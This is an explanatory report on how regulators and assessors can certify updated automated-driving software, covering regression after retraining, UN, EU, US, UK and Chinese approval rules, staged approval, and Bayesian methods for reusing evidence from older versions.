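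A change to one part can make another part unsafe even though nobody has touched it. Suppose the new perception software recognises scooters but takes a fifth of a second longer. At 30 km/h the shuttle covers another 1.7 metres in that time, so it needs 21.6 metres to stop instead of 19.9. The braking module's code is unchanged and still passes its three tests, but it brakes at 20 metres, which is no longer enough. Every claim in the safety case that relied on the old delay now lacks support, including the claim that the shuttle stops for people on the crossing.

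Certification has been slow to account for updates. Kusnirakova and Buhnova (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, reviewed vehicle standards from 2016 to 2022 and found that only seven included measures for updating a certified system. The others left it unclear whether an update would invalidate the certificate.

### Code, models, hardware and surroundings

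According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), the relevance of evidence depends on its context, which includes the vehicle and the conditions it drives in. That context can change when engineers edit code, retrain a model or install new hardware, or when the surroundings of an unchanged vehicle change. These changes differ mainly in how easily engineers can find out what else has changed.

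Edited code is the easiest kind of change to assess, because engineers can compare two versions line by line and trace which functions use the changed ones. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) scored the safety of three versions of Apollo, Baidu's driving system. Version 8.0 fixed 8 problems in the control module and 52 in the planning module, and scored clearly better than 7.0. Version 9.0 mostly reorganised the code, with hardly any changes to the planning and control algorithms, and scored about the same as 8.0.

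Small edits can multiply the amount of testing needed. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) examines five updates to two driver-assistance features, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Cars may have received different updates, which creates 11 new combinations of software. The full test suite has 224 tests and takes 59 hours of simulation, so running it on all 11 would take about 27 days.

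A retrained model offers no such comparison, because the two versions differ in millions of numbers that no engineer can interpret.

New hardware often makes the problem worse because a model learns the peculiarities of the sensors that recorded its training data. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that moving camera-based detectors to a different camera set-up reduced their accuracy by 19.6 per cent on average, although the most robust design lost only 7.2 per cent. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes the same problem for lidar, even when vehicles with different sensors drive in the same region.

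Changing the onboard computer can also change how a vehicle drives. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, shrank a small driving network to run on cheaper hardware, then stored its numbers less precisely. With 16 bits per number, it passed all five simulated courses. With 8 bits, it stopped correctly at stop lines but often never set off again. A second 8-bit version, trained to tolerate the lower precision, drove through the stop line in 11 of 16 runs. Converting the original, larger network to 8 bits did no harm. The simulator models a miniature toy town and the network is tiny, so the failures may not carry over to a real car. The more useful finding is that comparing the networks' outputs number by number would have made the version that ran the stop lines look better.

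The surroundings can also change while the vehicle stays the same. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a driving model trained only on data from Boston. Its planned paths were off by 0.61 metres on average in Boston and by 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The share of plans that led to a collision was 0.01 per cent in Boston and 0.10 to 0.51 per cent in the Singapore districts.

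The change of season is a milder case, and it happens without anyone deciding to change anything. In the worked example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 14 per cent of the situations a vehicle meets in autumn and winter are adverse, compared with 9 per cent in spring and summer. If the shuttle failed only in adverse situations, its failure rate would rise by more than half between a summer approval and its first winter.

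### Does a retrained model need complete retesting?

Koopman and Wagner argued that any fix to the training data requires complete revalidation. In ordinary code, repairing one function leaves unrelated functions alone. A trained model uses one set of numbers for all its tasks, and training adjusts them together to reduce the average error. Adding 2,000 pictures of children on scooters may therefore make the model worse at recognizing people in wheelchairs. Nobody can tell in advance which abilities will get worse, so engineers can't justify skipping any test.

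Researchers can measure this effect by counting negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting point. Both reached 78.3 per cent accuracy, but they disagreed on 10.4 per cent of the test images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one network with the other would introduce new errors on about 5 per cent of images without changing the accuracy. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found the same pattern in language models after the slightest changes to their training. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) found that flips are most likely when a model has to learn new categories, such as scooters, and that they sometimes occur in cases where the old model was confident.

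These tests looked at single answers, whereas a driving model's small errors can add up or cancel out over a trip. The most direct driving evidence comes from *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which updated two path planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, in seven steps, each using recorded driving from a different group of situations. The original and final versions of each planner then drove the same 56 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. A planner passed if it caused no collision, stayed on the road, drove in the right direction and made some progress.

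| Planner and update method | Passed before | Passes lost | Passes gained | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all weights retrained | 32 | 19 | 4 | 17 |
| PlanTF, small add-on modules | 32 | 12 | 4 | 24 |
| PlanTF, add-ons plus some old data | 32 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Diffusion Planner, all weights retrained | 48 | 14 | 3 | 37 |
| Diffusion Planner, small add-on modules | 48 | 28 | 2 | 22 |
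| Diffusion Planner, add-ons plus some old data | 48 | 1 | 2 | 49 |

Diffusion Planner lost more than half of its passes after training that changed only its add-on modules, which amount to 0.61 per cent of its size. Most of the loss came from a single training step, on scenes labelled "stationary". When those scenes came earlier in the sequence, the next step largely reversed the loss.

An update can change the verdict in many individual scenarios even when the overall pass rate changes little. A single update to PlanTF changed the verdict in 26 to 29 per cent of the scenarios unrelated to the new data, while the overall pass rate fell by 0.6 to 6 percentage points. Some of this is random, because two training runs that differed only in their random numbers gave different verdicts on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. That is still a problem for a certifier, since retraining on the same data can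 also turn a pass into a fail.

The results depend heavily on how the models are trained. Li and colleagues used research models and mostly trained them on new data alone, while a company that has kept its old recordings can train on old and new data together. When Li and colleagues did that, Diffusion Planner with add-ons recovered nearly all of its original driving score. No method clearly improved on the original planner, though, and on a larger set of 630 scenarios even the version trained with some old data scored slightly lower.

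Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to repair a fault almost identical to the shuttle's, in responding to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. They trained existing driving models on simulated examples of this situation, mixing recordings of ordinary driving into every round to help the models keep their existing abilities. For one model, ReCogDrive, the share of planned paths that avoided the pedestrian rose from 39 to 77 per cent, while its error on ordinary driving rose by only 3.1 per cent. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, reduced the loss of existing abilities by keeping the original model and switching to specially trained add-ons for hard cases. The share of test cases that got worse was 41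 per cent lower than when the whole planner was retrained.

The type of test matters as much as the training. AutoVLA, a second model that Luo and colleagues repaired, also improved when they checked its planned paths one at a time. But when the simulated car actually followed those paths, the share of runs in which it hit the pedestrian rose from 36 to 75 per cent. Further training, with the car following its own plans, reduced the share to 12 per cent. Similarly, a release rule based on the error of planned paths would have approved 6 of the 12 updated versions of PlanTF, all of which drove worse than the original.

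Koopman and Wagner were therefore right that a retrained model has to pass its old tests again. After retraining, models failed between one and 28 scenarios they had previously passed, and the engineers learned how many only by running the tests. Repeating every test is practical for simulated scenarios, which a company can rerun overnight on enough computers, but not for road mileage.

### What a monthly release can prove

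A company with 1,000 test cars that each cover 300 km a day drives 300,000 km a day. At that rate, it would take about 38 days to reach the benchmark of 11.5 million km without a collision, and about four years to reach the benchmark of 275 million miles (about 443 million km) without a death.

| | Collision benchmark | Fatality benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 1,000 cars | 38 days | About 4 years |
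| Cars needed to finish in 30 days | About 1,300 | About 49,000 |

A company that releases new software every month replaces each version before finishing either test. In a year it drives more than 100 million km, but no version drives more than about 9 million. Driving 9 million km without a collision supports a claim of no more than one collision per 3 million km, which is not enough to show that the version matches the human rate of one per 3.85 million.

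Road testing cannot even confirm the repair in that time. If the update is meant to remove a fault that caused one collision every 10 million km, the cars have to drive 30 million km without a repeat, which takes 100 days. At about four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would cover the collision distance in under two weeks and the fatality distance in about 16 months, but it drives those miles after the release, with passengers on board.

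The calculation assumes that each release starts from zero, as the University of York's post by Burton also did.

### When a small change really is small

Developers can argue that most updates are minor and easy to test, and that it would be absurd to repeat 11.5 million km of driving after correcting a bus stop's position on the map or a spelling mistake on the passenger display. This argument holds when engineers can list everything the change could affect, a step called change impact analysis, and have good tests for each item. For example, if someone corrects the braking module's threshold from 15 metres back to 20, the module's complete test suite can confirm the correction within seconds, and the tests of the door controls remain valid.

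The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether these conditions still hold. Apollo 9.0 was an extensive rewrite with little effect on safety scores, whereas a 0.2-second delay in perception upset the shuttle's entire stopping calculation. The conditions depend on how far the edit's effects reach. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that ordinary methods for retesting software assume effects stay local, which is not true of autonomous systems. Every action a vehicle takes changes what its sensors see next. If version 1.1 brakes a little earlier and stops a metre further back, a driver behind may be tempted to overtake at the crossing, a situation that version 1.0 never produced.

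Updating one part of a system can also disrupt the parts that depend on it. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) studies driving systems whose perception network passes internal codes to the planner. Retraining the perception network from a new random start shifts these codes slightly. In simulation, a simple conversion layer between the two networks corrected for this shift, and the vehicle completed 98 per cent of its routes. Changing the sensors shifted the codes much further.

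For a retrained model, the engineers can at least rerun every scenario that the old version passed. If there are 1,000 and all pass again, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.3 per cent of similar situations have turned from a pass to a fail. That is useful for a rarely used feature, but if the shuttle meets 1,000 such situations a day, it could still average three new failures a day.

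### The incentive to leave a fault alone

A certificate that lapses with every change penalises the manufacturer that repairs its vehicles. Suppose version 1.0 has a known fault that injures one person a month across a large fleet, and the engineers have a repair. The manufacturer can keep its certificate without further testing by leaving version 1.0 on the road, whereas releasing the repair means new tests, a delay and the risk that an assessor finds another problem. If the authority insisted on the collision benchmark first, the old fault would injure about one more person during the 38 days of driving. If it insisted on the fatality benchmark, the fault would injure about 48 people before the repair reached the road. Releasing the repair untested would also be risky, since it might introduce a worse fault.

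A manufacturer might also submit its repairs together once a year. That would spread the cost of approval, but people would be exposed to known faults for longer, and a release with 60 changes is harder to analyse than one with a single change. Yan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that companies updated trained models only sporadically, despite a steady stream of better ones, because of the risk of regressions. They were writing about software that needs no official approval, so a certificate adds another reason to wait. Recalls and lawsuits encourage faster repairs, but mostly after someone has been hurt.

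Letting updates through without review would remove the incentive to delay them, but the certificate would no longer describe the actual vehicle. Kusnirakova and Buhnova cite Cummings (2019), who warns that vehicles may become less safe if certification ignores software upgrades. Avoiding both problems would require the cost of approval to depend on how far a change's effects extend, and the manufacturer and the authority would need to agree on how to determine that.

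## What do the rules require when approved software changes?

Under the UN rules that the EU, Japan and South Korea apply, the manufacturer makes this judgement first, and an authority audits how it does so. Suppose the shuttle's maker wants to release three changes. The first corrects a spelling mistake on the passenger display. The second is version 1.1, whose retrained perception software recognises fast scooters but takes a fifth of a second longer. The third lets the shuttle drive a second route, which includes a roundabout.

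### An audited process and a software number

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires a manufacturer to run a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For every update, the manufacturer must record whether it affects an approved system, whether it adds or alters a function, and whether it could disturb anything else the vehicle needs to operate safely. If an over-the-air installation fails, the vehicle must return to its earlier software or reach a safe state.

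The regulation also gives software an identification number. Glama's *UN R156*, an online copy of the text, defines the number as covering all the software that contributes to the characteristics approved under one particular UN Regulation. An inspector can read the number from the vehicle. But the manufacturer has to change it only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so two shuttles with the same number may run different code. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions each number covers, and auditors can inspect it.

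For the spelling mistake, the maker records that the update affects nothing in the approval and sends it out without contacting anyone. Version 1.1 is harder to assess because a list of changed files would include only the perception software, even though the update also affects the braking module. A good procedure requires someone to trace the extra delay through to the stopping distance. The auditors can check that the procedure does this, but they do not test version 1.1 themselves. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026), a survey of vehicle software, finds that existing standards leave a gap in re-certifying safety claims after a vehicle has gone on sale, and that Regulation 156 only partly closes it.

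### Leave the approval alone, extend it or start again

If an update changes anything in the approval file, the manufacturer must tell the authority that granted the approval. The 1958 Agreement, the treaty behind UN Regulations, then lets that authority amend the approval or require a new one. An amendment can be a revision, which updates the documents without new tests, or an extension. The EU's framework regulation on type approval offers the same options.

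| Outcome | When it applies | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| No notice to the authority | The update affects nothing in the approval | Corrected spelling on the display |
| Revision | Details in the file change, but no new tests are necessary | A renamed software module |
| Extension | The authority needs new tests or inspections, or the certificate itself changes | The second route |
| New approval | The vehicle no longer belongs to the approved type | A redesigned ADS with different sensors |

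Version 1.1 does not clearly belong in any one category in the table. Its maker could call it an improvement to one component and apply for an extension, but an authority could reply that a retrained network changes the design of the ADS, which is part of what defines the type. Even with an extension, the authority has to decide which tests to repeat, and the treaty does not specify whether to repeat ten braking trials or all 50,000 simulated approaches to the school crossing.

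The approval system is also designed for vehicles about to be sold, while most updates go to vehicles already on the road. If the maker stops building the shuttle in 2028, its customers will still need updates in 2030. In May 2026 UN regulators discussed a proposal to let manufacturers extend an approval for registered vehicles after production ends and hold separate approvals for the software in registered and new vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules.

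The proposal would amend more than a dozen UN Regulations, including 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, and 171, which covers Level 2 driver assistance. The contents list of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) already includes sections on software identification and on extending an approval, so mainly the details are missing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* records that in September the regulators postponed the amended text to their next session. One of the suggested changes would drop a requirement for vehicles under Regulations 157 and 171 to comply with the newer version of Regulation 156.

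### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

Regulation 156 governs how updates are handled, not how well a vehicle drives. Two new texts cover driving performance for Levels 3 and above. At its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted the text of UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) and Global Technical Regulation 26. The two share their technical content but belong to different treaties.

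Regulation 185 is still a draft, which the UN Secretary-General notified governments of on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 Agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027 (United Nations, 2026). It would enter into force the same day, except in countries that have objected or chosen to wait. Countries that apply it would then recognise one another's approvals.

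Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, describes such texts as non-binding templates. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to give written notice if it decides it cannot.

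According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the working group told WP.29 in March that the drafters had chosen to rely on three things more than on fixed tests with pass marks.

The first is a safety management system, which covers how the company manages risk, trains its staff and supervises its suppliers throughout the vehicle's life. The authority audits the company for this, much as it does for software updates.

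The second is a safety case for the vehicle, which the authority reviews and can check with its own tests. An April 2026 proposal for the official guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let authorities run these tests in simulation and choose scenarios inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it.

The third is in-service monitoring, which requires the manufacturer to track how its vehicles perform and report serious events. This could supply the evidence that a new version cannot have before its release. However, the events that companies must report, such as crashes with injuries, are rare. The European Commission therefore presented a study of earlier warning signs in October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The study used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American collection of recorded driving, to test whether simple measures could distinguish crashes from normal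 driving. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832.

These scores mean the measures usually rate a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving. The study used recordings of human drivers, so it does not show that the same measures would reveal a bad software release. If they do, the shuttle's maker might notice within weeks, before any crash, that version 1.1 stops closer to people than version 1.0 did.

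### How big an update is too big?

Regulation 185 operates under the 1958 Agreement, so version 1.1 would be handled in the same way, by revision, extension or new approval. The regulators have not agreed which updates to an ADS should need a new assessment. "System updates and thresholds" was on the working group's list of future topics in May 2026 and was still on the list of second-phase work items the group published in September.

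A solution could take years. The group starts its new phase with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its final proposals are due by January 2029. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group expects at least two rounds of amendments in that time. Official guidance on both texts should come sooner and may go to a vote in March 2027. But the workshops that drafted it proposed no changes to the regulations' administrative provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). In a UN Regulation, those provisions include the rules on amending an approval. In the meantime, each authority will have to decide for itself, and two authorities may treat the same update differently.

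Retrained models are the most disputed case. A UN paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that must be verified, validated and assessed again before the manufacturer sends it out under Regulation 156. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a different approach, an "AI management system" that would cover how a company handles data, model development, testing and changes. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need to re-approve model updates.

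The Dutch proposal would save authorities a lot of work, and a company with good procedures is more likely to catch its own mistakes. But the ContinualDrive experiments, in which one round of retraining changed the verdict in more than a quarter of unrelated scenarios, give reason to prefer the stricter view. An audit of procedures can establish that the company reran its old tests, but under the Dutch proposal the company itself would judge whether the new failures are acceptable.

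The new texts also have gaps that affect first approvals as much as updates. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no instructions for assessing them, and that some assessment instructions don't correspond to any requirement. When software changes, an authority needs to know which parts of the assessment belong to which requirement so it can decide what to repeat.

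### The EU's limit on numbers

In the EU, the shuttle's maker would take version 1.1 to the national authority that approved version 1.0. The Commission's rules for the shuttle already cover the ADS as a whole, and Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its type-approval system soon after it is adopted.

The limit of 1,500 registrations per type per year was designed for sales, but it also affects updates. It reduces the harm that one bad release can do, because a fault in version 1.1 can reach only a small fleet, but it also restricts how much driving evidence a fleet can provide. If 1,500 shuttles each drove 240 km a day, they would cover the 11.5 million km of the collision benchmark in 32 days. A city with ten shuttles would need 13 years, so its operator would have to rely on tests or on data from other cities.

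When the European Commission lifted the limit for automated valet parking in March 2026, it added requirements instead of waiting for the systems to accumulate mileage. It said unlimited approval first required further rules on safety performance and validation in selected scenarios, suited to a system that drives only in parking areas and at very low speed. That approach works for a car park, where the list of scenarios is short, but a shuttle that shares the street with schoolchildren would need a much longer list.

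### The United States, Britain and China

In the United States, the manufacturer can install all three changes without asking NHTSA. It must notify the agency if an update repairs a safety defect, and it must not knowingly disable equipment that the vehicle needs to meet a federal standard. But Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for ADS is in force, so version 1.1 has no federal driving standard to meet. NHTSA's work on existing standards does not change this; the 14 rules it published on 3 June remove obsolete text, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

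NHTSA relies on evidence gathered after the software changes, such as crash reports. In 2026 it asked to renew its crash-reporting requirement for three years with a lighter reporting burden, according to a Federal Register notice. It is also preparing new voluntary guidance, whose proposed chapters include the safety case and the monitoring and improvement of vehicles after deployment. The public can comment until 31 July 2027. States can add their own conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

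The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to keep it that way. It argues that NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the technical staff to approve safety cases before release, and that extensive documentation can freeze a design and slow improvements. It also wants manufacturers to be able to adjust an ODD in small steps without "full recertification". Traffic rules vary between states and cities, and the Alliance sees no workable way to regulate a different software version for each. These are reasonable objections to reviewing every update, but they are weaker when applied to version 1.1, which changes how the vehicle perceives people.

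Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a second step to type approval. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it, and a named company remains responsible for how it drives. The minister can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and must monitor how authorised vehicles perform. The Act leaves it to more detailed rules to specify which updates need a fresh authorisation. As of June 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

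On paper, China has the strictest rules of the three. Since 2021 its industry ministry has told manufacturers not to add or update automated driving functions through online updates without approval. A mandatory national standard for software updates, GB 44496, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. On 30 July 2026 China published GB 44721, a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which will apply to new types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's delegate told UN regulators that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions.

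| System | Who decides whether version 1.1 may go out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN | The manufacturer first, then the approving authority if the update affects the approval | Regulation 156 in force; Regulation 185 open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
| EU | As under the UN rules, through a national authority | In force, with the 1,500 limit for the shuttle |
| United States | The manufacturer | In force; new voluntary guidance in preparation |
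| Britain | The manufacturer and the approving authority, with ministerial power over the authorisation | Full scheme planned for 2027 |
| China | The industry ministry | In force; GB 44721 starts to apply in July 2027 |

### Approving an update in stages

An authority could also approve version 1.1 gradually. In 2022 Georgios Bakirtzis, Steven Carr, David Danks and Ufuk Topcu proposed "dynamic certification", in which an authority certifies a system for particular uses in particular settings and revises that list as evidence arrives, instead of examining the system once before release. This resembles the proposal by Koopman and colleagues to certify one ODD at a time, but it makes revision a normal part of certification.

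For the shuttle, the first stage might be to rerun every scenario that version 1.0 passed. In the second, two shuttles might run the new software for 30 days, each with an attendant who can stop it. A shuttle that covers 240 km a day on a four-kilometre route passes the school 60 times a day, so the two would pass it 3,600 times in 30 days. If neither braked late, the 3/n rule would give 95 per cent confidence that version 1.1 brakes late on fewer than one pass in 1,200. The authority could then allow the new version on the rest of the fleet, or keep the attendants on board longer.

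Staged approval would get repairs onto the road sooner than full approval. It would also produce evidence about the version in use and limit the number of people exposed to a new fault. One in 1,200 is still a weak result for a shuttle that passes a school 60 times a day, so the attendant is as important as the statistics.

The main worry is that frequent small approvals weaken independent review. Suppose the shuttle's maker releases an update every month, and each one adds 0.05 seconds to the software's reaction time. After a year the delay has grown by 0.6 seconds, so at 30 km/h the shuttle travels another five metres before it starts to brake. An authority that compares each version only with the previous one would see a series of minor changes and miss the total increase.

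Continuous approval also makes the authority depend on the company's data and on a steady supply of qualified reviewers. The Alliance doubts that any country has the capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the global regulation envisages. It also notes that the regulation requires an independent review of the safety case but does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. It would like to allow reviewers from a separate part of the same company, as ISO 26262 does. This would make monthly reviews more practical, but the reviewers would work for the company whose release schedule depends on their decision.

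Authorities disagree about how to divide the work. Under the current UN rules, one authority can certify a company's update procedures while another approves its vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany reported a case in which this caused problems with assessment and enforcement, and proposed in March 2026 that the same authority should do both. The United Kingdom replied that management systems cover a manufacturer's whole organisation, so the change would greatly affect companies that work with several authorities. Industry groups warned that the same system might have to be approved two or three times. The German proposal would at least ensure that the authority assessing an updated version knows how the manufacturer decides which updates to report.

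Two safeguards would address much of the worry about staged approval. The authority could compare each new version with the last one it assessed in full, which would reveal the five metres. It could also choose some of the tests itself and keep their details secret until the day of testing. Global Technical Regulation 26 provides for confirmatory tests by the authority, but leaves each country to decide whether to run them.

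## How much evidence from the old version counts for the new one?

An authority that approves version 1.1, whether at once or in stages, has to decide how much of version 1.0's record to count. Suppose version 1.0 has handled 1,000 scenarios on its route without a failure. If the authority counts them all in favour of version 1.1, it relies on the successes of different software. If it counts none, it discards evidence about a vehicle with the same brakes and sensors on the same streets, and the manufacturer has to build a new record for every release.

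IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, comes close to the second extreme. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the standard accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They find this too harsh, because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does. The old record is therefore still partly relevant, but it is hard to work out how much.

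### Reasoning from the worst case

Bayesian statistics combines an assessor's beliefs before testing with the test results. The ordinary method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly any assessor can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, considers every set of probabilities that agrees with them, and uses the set that gives the lowest confidence in the vehicle.

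She has to show that the shuttle fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios. Suppose that, before any testing, she is 80 per cent confident that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000, perhaps because about four in five comparable systems turned out to be that good.

To find the worst case, she places each share of her belief where it helps the shuttle least. The 80 per cent covers shuttles that meet the target, and a clean test record supports them least if they fail as often as her belief allows, which is 1 in 10,000. The other 20 per cent does the most damage if it belongs to a shuttle that only just misses the target, at a shade over 1 in 1,000, because such a shuttle often gets through the tests. The chance of n clean scenarios is 0.9999ⁿ for the good shuttle and 0.999ⁿ for the bad one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the shuttle meets the target:

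confidence = (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ) / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

After 200 clean scenarios, the probability that started at 0.8 rises to 0.7842 / (0.7842 + 0.1637), or 0.827. After 1,000, it rises to 0.7239 / (0.7239 + 0.0735), or 0.908. Readers with different starting beliefs can substitute them for the 0.8 and 0.2.

| Confidence before testing | After 200 clean scenarios | After 1,000 | Clean scenarios needed for 0.95 |
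|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.711 | 3,270 |
| 0.8 | 0.827 | 0.908 | 1,730 |
| 0.9 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 830 |

The 3/p rule would require about 3,000 clean scenarios whatever the assessor believed beforehand. The conservative method can require more or fewer, so it matters a lot whether she can defend her starting figure. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern for road deaths. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that a vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as they are, instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. One who is only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

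In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the assessor again starts with 90 per cent confidence that the vehicle is at least 100 times safer than people, but one person dies during the test. Standard Bayesian methods then require about a billion miles to support the claim, and the conservative method requires 3.9 billion. The assessor's initial belief allows for the vehicle being almost perfect. An almost perfect vehicle would hardly ever kill anyone, so in the worst case one death counts heavily against the whole belief.

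### Adding the old record

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used this method in August 2026 to apply evidence from before a change to the changed vehicle. Their assessor holds the 80 per cent belief about the vehicle both before and after the change, and is 90 per cent confident that its failure rate is no higher afterwards. In their example, 1,000 clean scenarios from before the change replace about 120 from after it, so an old scenario counts for roughly an eighth as much as a new one.

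In this example, the same vehicle with the same software drives in the same city, first in winter and then in summer, when it meets fewer adverse situations. The researchers leave software updates to future work.

Their confidence levels also look too high. With 200 new scenarios and no old ones they report 0.844, but the worst case derived above satisfies all their assumptions and gives 0.827. With 1,000 old scenarios added they report 0.899, but Salako and colleagues' formula for the same assumptions gives 0.847. By that formula the 1,000 old scenarios count for about as much as 160 new ones, so their estimate of how much old scenarios count relative to new ones is more reliable than their confidence levels.

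The worst case behind the formula consists of four possibilities, which together satisfy every belief the assessor has stated.

| Probability | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Fails in 1 of 10,000 scenarios | Fails in 1 of 10,000 |
| 10% | Always fails | Fails in 1 of 10,000 |
| 10% | Never fails | Just misses the target |
| 10% | Just misses the target | Just misses the target |

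This has the odd result that clean scenarios from before the change can lower the assessor's confidence in the new version. The first one rules out the second row, in which the vehicle now meets the target, so confidence drops from 0.8 to 0.778. More clean scenarios raise it again by making the fourth row less likely. But they also favour the third row over the first, because a vehicle that never fails is more likely to have a long clean record than one that fails occasionally. In this example the old record is most useful at about 2,200 scenarios, when it replaces about 260 new ones. Beyond about 5,600, the assessor would do better to ignore it.

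Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, describe both effects and remove them with a stronger assumption called unconditional improvement. It assumes a 90 per cent probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's failure rate. If the old version is nearly perfect, the new one is then probably nearly perfect too, and a longer clean record for the old version always increases confidence in the new one.

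However long the old version's clean record is, it can raise the assessor's starting confidence in the new version from 80 to at most 90 per cent, because she is only 90 per cent sure of the comparison. To reach 95 per cent, she still needs at least 830 clean scenarios with the new version, compared with 1,730 without the old record.

### When the software itself changes

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied software replacement in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Their typical case is a nuclear plant that replaces its protection system. They calculate the expected failure rate, which is the average over all the failure rates the assessor considers possible.

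Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system is 11 per cent, because it could fail every time if either belief is wrong. Ten tests without a failure bring this down to 0.5 per cent, and 1,000 bring it close to 0.1 per cent. More tests cannot bring it below 0.1 per cent, because she has given no reason to think that the old system was any better than that.

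Littlewood and colleagues also warn that an assessor who is certain the new system is no worse than the old one is not necessarily being cautious if she applies her probabilities for the old system unchanged to the new one. In one of their examples, after 10,000 tests without a failure, this method gives an expected failure rate of about 8 in 100,000, while the true worst case is about 14 in 100,000. The method assumes that if the old system is poor, the new one is equally poor, in which case the tests would probably have exposed it. The new system could instead be mediocre, meaning better than the old one and good enough to pass the tests.

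Zhao and colleagues applied the "no worse" belief to a new version of a driverless vehicle. The old version had driven 69 million miles without a death. The goal is again 95 per cent confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| Certain | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

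In the last case the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessment of the old version started from a 90 per cent chance that it was 100 times safer than people, while the assessment of the new one starts only from the weaker belief that it is no worse than the old. A manufacturer that could defend the original belief separately for the new version would do better to start again from that belief.

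All of these calculations depend on what the company recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening for no reason or by missing a real danger. If the log counts failures without giving their type, even an assessor trying to be cautious may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Ideally, a company would store the software version, sensor inputs and driving conditions with every decision, so that analysts could later judge which decisions were wrong. That is hardest when the monitor intervened, because analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

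The formulas also treat the outcomes of different scenarios as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how assessors can include their doubts about this assumption in the calculation.

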